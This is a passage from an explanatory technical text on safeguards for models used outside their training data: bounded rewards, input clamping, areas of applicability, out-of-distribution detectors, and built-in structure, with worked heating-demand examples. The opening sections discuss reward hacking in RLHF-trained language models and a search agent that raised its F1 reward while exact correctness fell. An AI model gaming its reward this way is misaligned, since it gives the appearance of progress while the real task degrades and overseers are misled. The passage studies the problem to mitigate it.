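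Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of transforming the scores while training a small language model, Gemma2-2B, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the starting model, then applies a sigmoid to the difference. Raising an answer's score from equal to the reference to 2 points above it increases the reward by 0.38, but raising it from 6 points above to 8 increases the reward by only 0.002. After one pass through the training data, another language model judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. The table gives the win rates, adjusted for answer length.

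| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved. As the language model learned to get higher scores, the running mean rose, and the upper limit rose with it. When the team used a fixed upper limit instead, setting it lower reduced reward hacking.

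The large gap between 0.1 and 70.8 per cent mostly reflects when the team measured. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid had only a limited effect on the best win rate during training. Its main benefit was that the win rate stayed high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop before it fell. This fits the view that bounding slows the exploitation of a flawed ranking without changing the ranking. Bounded rewards also make the critic's training more stable, which may explain part of the benefit. The effect was smaller with a training method that has no critic.

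A bounded reward can still lead to bad answers if training optimises it strongly enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates this exactly for a system with only five possible outputs, so the reward has a maximum. The reward overrates two outputs that are poor but initially rare. As optimisation becomes stronger, true quality first rises from 0.31 to 0.67 because the system mainly moves away from other weak outputs. It then falls to 0.40 as the two overrated outputs become dominant.

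The harm also depends on which answers the reward model misranks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful for training. Measures that account for this usually predicted a language model's final performance better than a count of misranked pairs, though the correlation could still be weak. A reward model may therefore need no limit on its output even if it makes many errors, but a single harmful error can make such a limit fail.

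*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent with an F1 score as its reward, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Narrowing the reward's range would not have fixed this. The paper recommends designing the reward so that an agent can raise it only by getting closer to a correct answer.

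## Restricting the inputs a model may answer for

A safeguard can also check the input before the model runs. Suppose an analyst trusts the heating model only between 0 and 15 °C, and the temperature is 30 °C. The system can give the model 15 °C, the nearest value in the range, or it can skip the model and use a fallback, such as a human forecaster.

### Moving the input to the edge

If the permitted range runs from a to b, moving inputs to its edge (often called clamping) replaces the model's answer f(x) with

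f(min(b, max(a, x))).

If inputs are clipped to the training range, a model f returns f(b) for every input above b, the top of that range. Any model's prediction then stays constant above b, as a decision tree's does. At 30 °C, the straight-line heating model predicts 40 instead of −20.

Clipping the output to the range of the winter records gave the same forecast, but the two safeguards can differ. Suppose a network's curve bent just before 15 °C and then rose by 2 units per degree. Its forecast for the 30 °C day would be 70, which is within the output limits of 40 and 100, so clipping would not change it, but clamping the input would lower it to 40. True demand is 80, so clamping would make a fairly good forecast much worse.

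The error of a clamped model depends on how much the true curve changes beyond the edge of the training range, b. If the curve changes by at most L units per degree, the error at x is at most the error at b plus L·(x − b). The town's demand never changes by more than 5 units per degree, so the bound is 5 units at 16 °C and 75 at 30 °C, where the actual error is 40. Clamping is therefore reasonable for inputs slightly outside the range. But L describes the curve outside the data, so it cannot be determined from the winter records.

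### Drawing the permitted region

The simplest rule for a model with several inputs is to check that each one is within its own training range. Suppose a model has two inputs between 0 and 1, and they differ by at most 0.05 in every training example. The data then lie in a band along the diagonal that covers about 10 per cent of the unit square. The point (0, 1) passes both checks, but it is at least 0.67 away from every training point.

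The model has little basis for an answer outside the band of training data. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ differ by at most 0.1 inside the band, but at (0, 1) they return 1, 0 and 2. Clamping each input to its training range does not help, because it moves a point such as (−0.5, 1.5) to (0, 1).

The convex hull excludes (0, 1), but it has other weaknesses. If the training data contain no values between 0.3 and 0.7, the hull still includes (0.5, 0.5), even though that point is at least 0.28 from any training point. It also excludes (0.2, 0.26), even though that point is less than 0.01 outside the band.

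A rule based on the distance to the nearest training point can get all three cases right, but that distance depends on the units. Recording daylight in minutes instead of hours makes every difference in daylight 60 times as large. An input that hardly affects the output can also make a familiar case look far from the training data. Someone also has to choose the distance beyond which the model shouldn't answer.

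### Hull rules with many inputs

When a model has many input variables, a rule that accepts only points inside the convex hull of the training data excludes almost everything. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 input variables, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples.

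Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary, as the REx paper points out. The outermost 5 per cent of the radius contains about 10 per cent of a disc's area, but 99.4 per cent of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features that a trained image network computes, and counted how many test images were inside the hull of the training images.

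| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small colour photographs | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull for all 512 features is also inside it for any subset of them, so the share of test images inside the hull for the full set cannot be higher than the share for a subset. A rule that refuses inputs outside the hull would therefore reject most of these ordinary test images, including many that the network would classify correctly. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor performance.

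*Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that image classification requires extrapolation in this sense, even with 64 features, but describes the extrapolation as significant yet limited. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the choice of space. He compressed the 128 values in a network's last hidden layer to four or eight numbers and found that the network could still classify images from them. In that smaller space, almost all test images were inside the hull.

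A circle shows how both results can hold. A new point on a circle is always outside the polygon formed by the training points, unless it coincides with one of them. But if we describe each point by its angle alone, the new point lies between two neighbours. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates we use. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points look more interior than they are.

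Bonnasse-Gahot also found that distance to the nearest training image predicted the network's mistakes better than hull membership did, which matters more for a safeguard than his other finding. He compressed each image to 16 numbers, which left about half the test images outside the hull, so he could compare them with those inside. The pattern was less consistent for simple networks on colour photographs, which these networks classified poorly.

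### The area of applicability

Environmental scientists use a distance rule to decide which parts of a map to trust. They might measure soil carbon at a few hundred sites, then train a model to predict it elsewhere from climate and terrain. *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposed restricting such maps to an "area of applicability", where the model's error should on average match its cross-validation error.

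The method first rescales each input by its mean and standard deviation, then multiplies the result by the input's importance in the model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error rises when someone shuffles that input's values. The dissimilarity index of a new place is the distance from its weighted inputs to those of the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between all pairs of training points. An index of 0 means that the inputs match a training example.

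To set the threshold, the method computes the index for each training point using only training points outside that point's cross-validation fold. The threshold is the largest of these values after removing outliers, which are values more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. Meyer and Pebesma's earlier preprint of the same title (2020) used the 95th percentile instead.

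In the winter records, which have one day at each whole degree from 0 to 15 °C, the permitted region depends on how cross-validation groups the days. The average distance between two days is 5.67 degrees. With one input, the rescaling and weighting cancel out. If cross-validation holds out one day at a time, every day has a neighbour 1 degree away, so the threshold is 1/5.67, or 0.18, and the region ends at 16 °C. If it holds out blocks of four neighbouring days, the threshold is 4/5.67, or 0.71, and the region extends to 19 °C. A 30 °C day has an index of 2.6, so it falls outside both regions.

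All winter demand follows one line, so the straight-line model predicts the held-out days perfectly either way. An analyst using this method would therefore expect almost no error at 19 °C, where the model forecasts 24 units but true demand is 40.

### Tests of the method

Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks. In each, a random forest learned an invented quantity from 25 to 100 sites in Europe and predicted it for the whole continent. On average, the error inside the permitted area matched the cross-validation error, but the error outside was considerably larger. In one example, with values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

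The index was less successful at estimating the error at individual places within the permitted area. On average across the simulations, local error estimates based on it explained only 21 per cent of the variation in the true error.

Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimation of local training data point densities* that the index uses only the nearest training point, so a single isolated site can bring a region that the data barely cover into the permitted area. They instead counted the training points within the threshold distance. In a simulation with 100 randomly placed sites, this count explained 74 per cent of the variation in error inside the permitted area, compared with 57 per cent for the index. With clustered sites, the figures were 71 and 40 per cent.

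In the same study, with random sites, the permitted area covered 90 per cent of the map and had an error of 0.044, compared with 0.101 for the whole map. The 10 per cent of the map where predictions were refused therefore accounted for more than 80 per cent of the total squared error.

Other tests have also found larger errors on unfamiliar inputs, but they found errors on accepted inputs too. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that random forests' errors on held-out data generally grew as the data became less like the training set. *Rethinking the applicability domain analysis in QSAR models* examined five published models that predict molecules' properties from their structure. Predictions wrongly marked as reliable were concentrated in the groups of molecules with the highest error rates. A single boundary around the training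 data can therefore include whole groups on which the model performs badly.

### What a check on inputs misses

The mapping simulations used one fixed rule for each map, so they tested only covariate shift. The index cannot detect a changed rule, so a 5 °C day in the newly insulated town still has an index of 0 even though the forecast is much too high. The same limit applies to any check that uses only the inputs, including learned novelty detectors. Meyer and Pebesma describe their area as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, partly because the model may lack an input that matters in some places.

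Restricting inputs also excludes unusual cases, which may be the ones where people most need an answer. A utility can forecast demand on a mild winter day from experience, but it needs help with a heatwave. In *Mapping soil organic carbon stocks in Nepal's forests*, the places outside the area of applicability were a small part of the forest, concentrated at the highest elevations. The map would therefore have gaps in the areas that matter most to someone studying carbon in high mountain forests.

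*Soil carbon in the world's tidal marshes* applied the same method and removed the predictions outside the permitted area from its map. Leaving them out is more honest than printing unsupported numbers, but the gaps can cause errors later. Anyone who adds up the carbon on such a map and reports the sum as the total is in effect assuming that the missing places contain none.

Refusing inputs can also make a model's score misleading. In the test with random sites, leaving out a tenth of the map cut the reported error by more than half, although the model had not improved. A fair report would give the share of refused cases and the fallback method's error on them.

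### Flagged ozone readings over Antarctica

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), a first-hand account from NASA, corrects a well-known story about automatic checks. In that story, NASA's software rejected very low satellite readings as errors, and nobody at NASA noticed until British scientists reported the ozone hole in May 1985.

The software had a similar limit, although it was not a learned model. It relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals between 200 and 650 Dobson units (a measure of all the ozone above a point on the ground). It flagged values far outside this range because it could not process them reliably. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the lower cut-off at 180 units.

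NASA was months behind in processing data and did not reach the October 1983 readings until June 1984. According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team then checked the satellite readings against those from a ground station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high. The station's readings were wrong, probably because of an operator's mistake, and the scientists responsible later retracted them. New data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. In December, the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British paper appeared first.

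Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own organisation's work. Joseph Farman, who led the British study, gave a less favourable account in an interview quoted in a comment on Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of the October data and that nobody was looking at it. But he also said that NASA knew about the low values before his paper came out, so both accounts contradict the popular version on that point.

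NASA kept the flagged readings, so the evidence was not lost. The team was falsely reassured by data from the ground station, which it had good reason to trust. When a model refuses to answer and the case goes to a second source, an error in that source can still lead to the wrong conclusion.

NASA eventually solved the problem by extrapolating the standard profiles in a straight line below 200 units, which let the software process the low readings. The extrapolated profiles did not have quite the right shape, but later maps with corrected profiles showed that the errors had not been large.

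### When restriction fixes the error

Restriction works well when the rule inside the permitted region is stable, the training data cover that region well, and a competent fallback handles the rest. If the system refuses a share r of cases, its mean squared error is

(1 − r)·A + r·B,

where A is the model's mean squared error on the cases it answers and B is the fallback's on the cases it refuses. Refusal therefore lowers the overall error only if the fallback beats the model on the refused cases. Clamping is a special case in which the fallback is the model's own answer at the edge.

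Some systems have a good fallback for unfamiliar inputs. When a random forest imitates a conventional convection scheme inside a climate model, the climate model could return to the original scheme for any column of air unlike those in the forest's training data. This would take more computing time, but the forest can at best match the original scheme. The heating analyst has a fallback only if someone knows how the town, or a similar one, uses energy in summer.

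Refused cases also show where new data would help most. Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the index to choose the next places to sample, which would enlarge the permitted area. Climate researchers did something similar by training on two climates, which brought the conditions between them within the range of the data. The heating model could likewise be retrained with demand recorded on summer days.

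## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Distance to the nearest training example works as a test for a heating model with one or two inputs, but it works poorly on raw photographs because two pictures of the same dog can differ in every pixel. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection therefore often relies on values that a trained network computes from the input. A detector combines these values into a score and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold, so that the system can use a fallback.

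Most research on such detectors concerns image classifiers, where an unfamiliar input is usually a picture of something outside the network's classes, such as an aeroplane when the network was trained only on cats and dogs.

### Four quantities a detector can use

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's highest confidence, max p(c|x) over all classes c, falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it would flag a picture that gets confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Confidence does fall on many unfamiliar pictures, because the network's predictions revert to a constant. But a ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

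A second approach trains several networks from different random starting weights and measures how much they disagree. For classifiers, a common measure uses entropy, H, which is higher when confidence is spread more evenly over the classes:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both networks had given 0.5 to each class, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero.

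When networks predict a number, the spread of their predictions plays the same role. However, similar networks tend to extrapolate similarly. Six ReLU networks trained on the winter records would continue roughly the same line and predict about −20 units for a 30 °C day. *Exactness at Inference* measured this on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At distances beyond the training range, the networks' disagreement was only 9 per cent of their error.

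Other detectors measure distance in the network's features, usually the values in its last hidden layer. If e is the list of features for a new input and μ_c is the average list for class c, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

min over c of (e − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)ᵀ,

where Σ records how much the features vary, separately and together. This measures each difference against the usual spread. If the features vary independently, a difference of 5 adds 0.25 for a feature with a standard deviation of 10, but 25 for one with a standard deviation of 1.

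The fourth quantity is the estimated density of the training data, p(x). The detector fits a probability distribution to the training inputs or their features, then flags new inputs where the density is low. If winter temperatures followed a bell curve with a mean of 7.5 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, the density at 30 °C would be about 0.00004 of its peak.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. This share is the miss rate used below. Another measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as less familiar than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

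### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that none of these quantities measures whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence, for example, measures how clearly one known class outscores the others.

A network can be less confident on a picture that resembles its training data because the picture is ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show several of those classes at once. Networks trained on ImageNet were less confident on these photographs. Confidence and related scores separated these ambiguous photographs from pictures of new objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

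A network can also assign high confidence to a picture unlike its training data. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified them as trucks, with almost the same confidence as for real trucks. The network had learned features that separate cars from trucks, and the dogs happened to fall on the truck side. In larger networks trained on ImageNet, confidence also failed to distinguish pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

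Across 14 image networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, confidence missed an average of 66.5 per cent of the pictures, and three similar scores also missed more than 60 per cent. Miss rates were also high for a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors missed 95 to 96 per cent of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83 to 88 per cent of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so the model may still classify many of the missed pairs correctly.

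Feature distance fails when training never required the network to distinguish the new kind of input from a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

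Even when some features reveal the difference, the other features can obscure it. When the team used each unfamiliar set to select the most useful combinations of features for detecting it, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for new objects worked worse for textures and plants. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear cannot make this selection in advance.

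Density has a similar weakness. In an example from the paper, familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve shifted to mean 2. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar values has an AUROC of 0.86, because it flags very low values as well as very high ones. Ranking higher values as more likely to be unfamiliar gives 0.92. The best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which cannot be learned from the training data.

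### Larger networks and training on outliers

Larger networks with more training data are generally better at detection, but they improve slowly on difficult images. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of each of 12 networks to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Ordinary detectors don't have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on new objects resembling ImageNet's classes. The team calls this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because the classifier could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups and a more flexible one might do better.

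Adding more training data of the same kind can make disagreement less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Disagreement partly reflects a shortage of training data, so it shrinks as data accumulate, even on inputs unlike any in the training set. In an experiment with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer represented the uncertainty due to limited data, and detection got worse as the number of training images grew.

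Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the network to spread its confidence for those images evenly over all classes. In a test on small photographs, this improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on pictures of familiar classes that had been altered or came from a different source. This is a serious drawback for users who need a correct label for a blurry picture more than a warning that it is blurry.

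Another option is to add a class for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### How well current detectors perform

Stronger networks and detectors can achieve miss rates well below 66.5 per cent. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, an accurate image classifier. The table gives the miss rate of the best detector for each set of unfamiliar images.

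| Unfamiliar images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied objects | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked for familiar classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, new object classes | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are somewhat better than a developer could expect in practice, because a developer would have to choose a detector before seeing the unfamiliar images. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks with this training, so the 18.8 per cent is weak evidence about detecting objects that are new to the network.

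Errors in a benchmark can make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose unfamiliar set included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

A detector can miss far more new images when they resemble the familiar ones. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested one detector with small photographs from 100 classes as the familiar data. The detector failed to flag 60 per cent of photographs from another collection with ten classes, but only 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits.

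The unfamiliar images in Fi-ImageNet-1k resemble the training classes unusually closely. All 655 come from ImageNet itself, where labellers had put them in the wrong class. For example, a picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, another kind of fish. Because every image had already misled people, the miss rate on this set is higher than it would be for ordinary unfamiliar pictures. But these are also the images where a user is least likely to notice a wrong answer.

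Every combination of network and detector missed at least 51 per cent of these images. The best results came from vision-language models, which measure how well a picture matches a written label. The detector adds up the picture's similarity to the 1,000 familiar class names and to a list of other names. The score is the familiar names' share of that total. If the familiar names contribute 6 and the others 14, the score is 6/20, or 0.3.

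Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model suggest about 19,600 names of other things closely related to the familiar classes. With this list, the best vision-language model missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images. When they instead supplied the correct names of the objects in the test, the model missed only 6 per cent. Its features therefore contained enough information to recognise most of the images as unfamiliar, but the detector needed the right names. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that a detector needs some information about what it should detect.

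A detector that misses few unfamiliar inputs can still raise mostly false alarms if such inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector misses 17 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar ones. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 83 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 4,995 familiar ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. If flagged inputs go to a human expert, almost all the inputs the expert reviews will be familiar.

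### Keeping confidence low far from the data

Developers can train the classifier to have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, rather than look for a better score. Hein and colleagues added random noise images to the training data and penalised the network's confidence in its top class for each one. A stronger version first searches for small changes to a noise image that raise this confidence, then applies the penalty to the altered image.

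In a network trained to classify small photographs into ten classes, the stronger method lowered average confidence on noise from 83 to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. Average confidence fell from 100 to 11 per cent on noise that the team had altered to raise it. The network became no less accurate on familiar photographs. The miss rate for unfamiliar images fell from 78 to 12 per cent on house numbers but stayed at 71 per cent on photographs from 100 other classes.

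This training does not guarantee low confidence far from the data. The team scaled up noise images until confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The training raised the typical scaling factor needed from 8 to 45 for the ten-class network, but left it at 9.9 for a network with 100 classes.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) obtains a guarantee by adding a "none of these" class. The score of an ordinary class is a weighted sum of the features, while the score of the extra class is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights, plus a constant.

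With a single feature t, an original class might score 5t and the extra class 0.1t² − 10. At t = 10, the original class scores 50 and the extra class 0, but at t = 100, the extra class scores 990 and the original class 500. The team proved that with this design, the confidence in an original class never approaches 1 as an input is scaled up without limit. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually scores highest along almost every direction, as long as at least one feature keeps growing.

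The table compares training methods on the ten classes of small photographs. The distant inputs are noise images with values up to 10,000 times too large, and the realistic column shows average results over six other sets of images.

| Method | Distant inputs missed | Realistic images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 6% |
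| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6% |
| Density model fitted to the features | 0% | 38% |

The squared features fixed the distant cases without worsening detection on the realistic ones. However, a simple range check on pixel values would also have caught the distant images. The guarantee is more useful for inputs with no natural limits, and it does not cover a new object in an ordinary photograph.

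Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation also prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, although its bound on the class scores may be too loose to help.

### A climate model that switches its correction off

The clearest benefit from detection comes from climate modelling, where a physical model was available as the fallback. In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to correct a climate model with a 200 km grid. They ran this model while continually pulling it towards a more detailed simulation with a 3 km grid. The networks learned to predict the size of the pull on temperature and humidity from the state of each column of air. Over a simulated year, the corrections reduced the error in average rainfall by 13 to 21 per cent.

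The networks already limited their output to about three times the largest corrections in the training data. Even so, when Kwa and colleagues also corrected the winds, temperature errors grew rapidly within seven days and the model eventually became unstable.

Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, added a switch for each column:

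rate of change = physical model + η × learned correction.

The switch η is 1 if the column resembles the training data and 0 if it does not. A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns the region occupied by a set of examples, sets the switch. It compares the new column x with a small number of stored training columns xᵢ and calculates

Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²),

where training sets the weights αᵢ. If the sum is below the lowest value found for any training column, the correction is switched off. With temperatures at 79 heights and the team's choice of γ, a column that differs from a stored one by half a standard deviation at every height has a similarity of 0.37. At one full standard deviation, the similarity is only 0.02.

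The table compares year-long runs with the detailed simulation. The temperature is the yearly average about 1.5 km above sea level.

| Run | Correction off | Temperature error | Rainfall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 2.09 K | 1.78 mm/day |
| Always corrected, without winds | 0% | 1.86 K | 1.43 mm/day |
| Always corrected, with winds (crashed after 38 days) | 0% | 2.43 K | 3.39 mm/day |
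| With winds, range check | 36% | 5.15 K | 3.57 mm/day |
| With winds, support vector machine | 51% | 1.53 K | 1.24 mm/day |

The best run used the learned correction only about half the time, yet it had smaller errors than the uncorrected run and both always-corrected runs. This worked because the run could switch immediately to the physical model in any flagged column. The physical model is less accurate on average, but it is stable and does not depend on the column resembling the training data.

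A good fallback also helps little if the detector triggers it too late. In the run that crashed, the upper air over the tropics became warmer than expected, which probably took it outside the training data, and the temperature eventually shot up. The support vector machine switched the correction off early enough to prevent this warming. The range check, which flagged a column only if the temperature at some height was outside its training range, switched it off too late. This prevented a crash, but the tropics stayed too warm, the correction stayed off in nearly every column there, and the final error was more than twice that of the uncorrected model.

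Detection can also be unnecessary if a model is already stable. When Sanford and colleagues added their detector, a support vector machine, to the stable version without winds, the temperature error rose from 1.86 to 1.97 K. All the tests used the same simulated year as the training data, and the unfamiliar columns came from errors that built up during the run. The results therefore do not show how the detector would perform in a warmer climate.

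*Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) describes a more gradual fallback in another climate model. When the neural network has low confidence in moist, unstable air, the model mixes in a conventional convection scheme. The model ran stably for 20 simulated years. The team attributes this stability to noise added during training and credits the mixing with improving accuracy.

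### Distant questions with known answers

Training data can determine the correct answer even for an input far from them. *Exactness at Inference* tests this with the function sin(x² + y²). It trains networks on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tests them at distances between 2.2 and 4.

The sine repeats whenever x² + y² increases by 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, x² + y² is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, the value at a distance of 1.65. The answer at 3 is therefore the same as at 1.65, which is inside the training range. In this way, 56.3 per cent of the distant test points have the same answer as a point inside the training range.

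Six networks trained on the data did not learn this pattern. At the points where the pattern determines the function's value, their average error was 4.43, although the function stays between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement with each other was only about a quarter of that error, so someone who used it as a margin of uncertainty would have trusted the predictions far too much.

Both disagreement and distance to the nearest training point were higher for the settled points, making them look more uncertain than the others. The settled points were on average 1.16 units from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the rest. Disagreement separated the settled points from the rest with an AUROC of 0.69, and distance did so with 0.67, both in the wrong direction.

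The paper calls refusing to answer the settled points a false abstention, but refusing is a mistake only for a model that has found the repeating formula. The networks were about equally wrong on the settled and unsettled points, with an error of 4.21 on the unsettled ones, so it was sensible to reject their predictions on both. In the paper, a search through possible formulas found the repeating one, but only when sine was among the permitted building blocks. The test therefore shows that distance cannot be used to tell whether a question has a known answer, but it does not rule out using distance to detect a network's errors.

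### Why the insulated houses raise no flag

Flagging an input as unfamiliar does not improve the forecast, and a careless response to the flag can hide an error or create one. Suppose the model correctly forecasts demand of 140 units on a −10 °C day, but a detector flags the day as unfamiliar and the system automatically substitutes average winter demand, 70 units. The operator sees an ordinary-looking figure that is only half the true demand. Showing the flag and both numbers would at least let the operator question the replacement.

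The absence of a flag can be just as misleading. On a 5 °C day in the newly insulated town, the model forecasts about 80 units, but the houses use 56. Distance and density checks don't flag the day because the training records cover similar temperatures well. Checking for disagreement between networks doesn't help either, since several networks trained on the old records would all forecast about 80.

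Comparing forecasts with meter readings does reveal the change. Suppose the model's errors on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 5 units. A miss of 24 units is almost five times as large, so the first reading would already be suspicious. If only a tenth of the houses had new insulation, the forecast would be 2.4 units too high, which is normal on a single day. But if the daily errors are independent, their average over 39 days has a standard deviation of 0.8 units, so an average miss of 2.4 would stand out.

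This monitoring works only after the outcome is known. A utility can read its meters the next day, but a company that buys houses may wait months to learn what they sell for. In a heatwave, checking the temperature against the training range can warn the operator before anyone uses the forecast, while the meter readings arrive too late to help that day.

Outcomes also provide examples of the new rule, which no detector can get from the inputs. After the first 5 °C day, the analyst knows that demand was 70 per cent of the forecast. If the insulation reduces demand by the same share on every heating day, multiplying later forecasts by 0.7 fixes the error. At 0 °C, the corrected forecast would be 70 units instead of 100.

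## Building the right form into the model

An analyst who knows how the town uses energy in summer can build that knowledge into the heating model. With the full demand curve built in, the model correctly forecasts 80 units for a 30 °C day, even though the records include no warm days. Unlike clipping, input limits and detectors, which reduce the harm from a bad prediction, this approach is meant to make the prediction correct. However, it always relies on an assumption that the training data cannot confirm.

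### A minimum built into a graph network

ReLU networks can extrapolate straight lines, so Xu and colleagues looked at problems where the designer can supply everything else. One is finding the shortest route through a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by edges. On a road map, the nodes are junctions and each edge has a travel time. The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves the problem by repeating one update at every junction u:

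d(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where d(v) is the best time found so far from the start to v, and w(v, u) is the time from v to u. Suppose u has two neighbours. One is 3 minutes from the start and 4 minutes from u, and the other is 5 minutes from the start and 1 minute from u. The update gives min(7, 6), or 6 minutes.

A graph neural network works in similar rounds. In each round, a small network processes the values from each neighbour, and the node combines the results. If the node takes the minimum of the results, the small network only has to learn the linear function d + w. If the node adds the results, as is more common, the small network has to learn a nonlinear function, which it is unlikely to extrapolate.

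Xu and colleagues trained both versions on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge weights between 1 and 5. They tested both on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes, in some cases with weights up to 10. Only the version with the minimum extrapolated well. However, every route in the data used at most three edges, so the larger graphs did not require more rounds of updates. The test therefore provides little evidence about longer routes.

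Errors were also larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. For a related task, finding the largest number of neighbours of any node, the team proved that an infinitely wide network with a built-in maximum learns the right answer if the training graphs are varied enough. A training set made only of rings is not varied enough, because every node in a ring has two neighbours.

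Designers can also put the nonlinear part into the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of three bodies under gravity. The bodies were at least 30 metres apart in training and 1 to 20 metres apart in one of the tests. Networks that received masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly. They did better with an extra input for each pair of bodies, equal to the mass of the other body times the difference in position, divided by the cube of the distance. By Newton's law, this is the gravitational pull, up to a constant. The input adds no information, since the network could calculate it from the others, but it leaves only a linear function to learn.

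These changes made less difference inside the training range, so an ordinary validation test would not have shown how much they matter.

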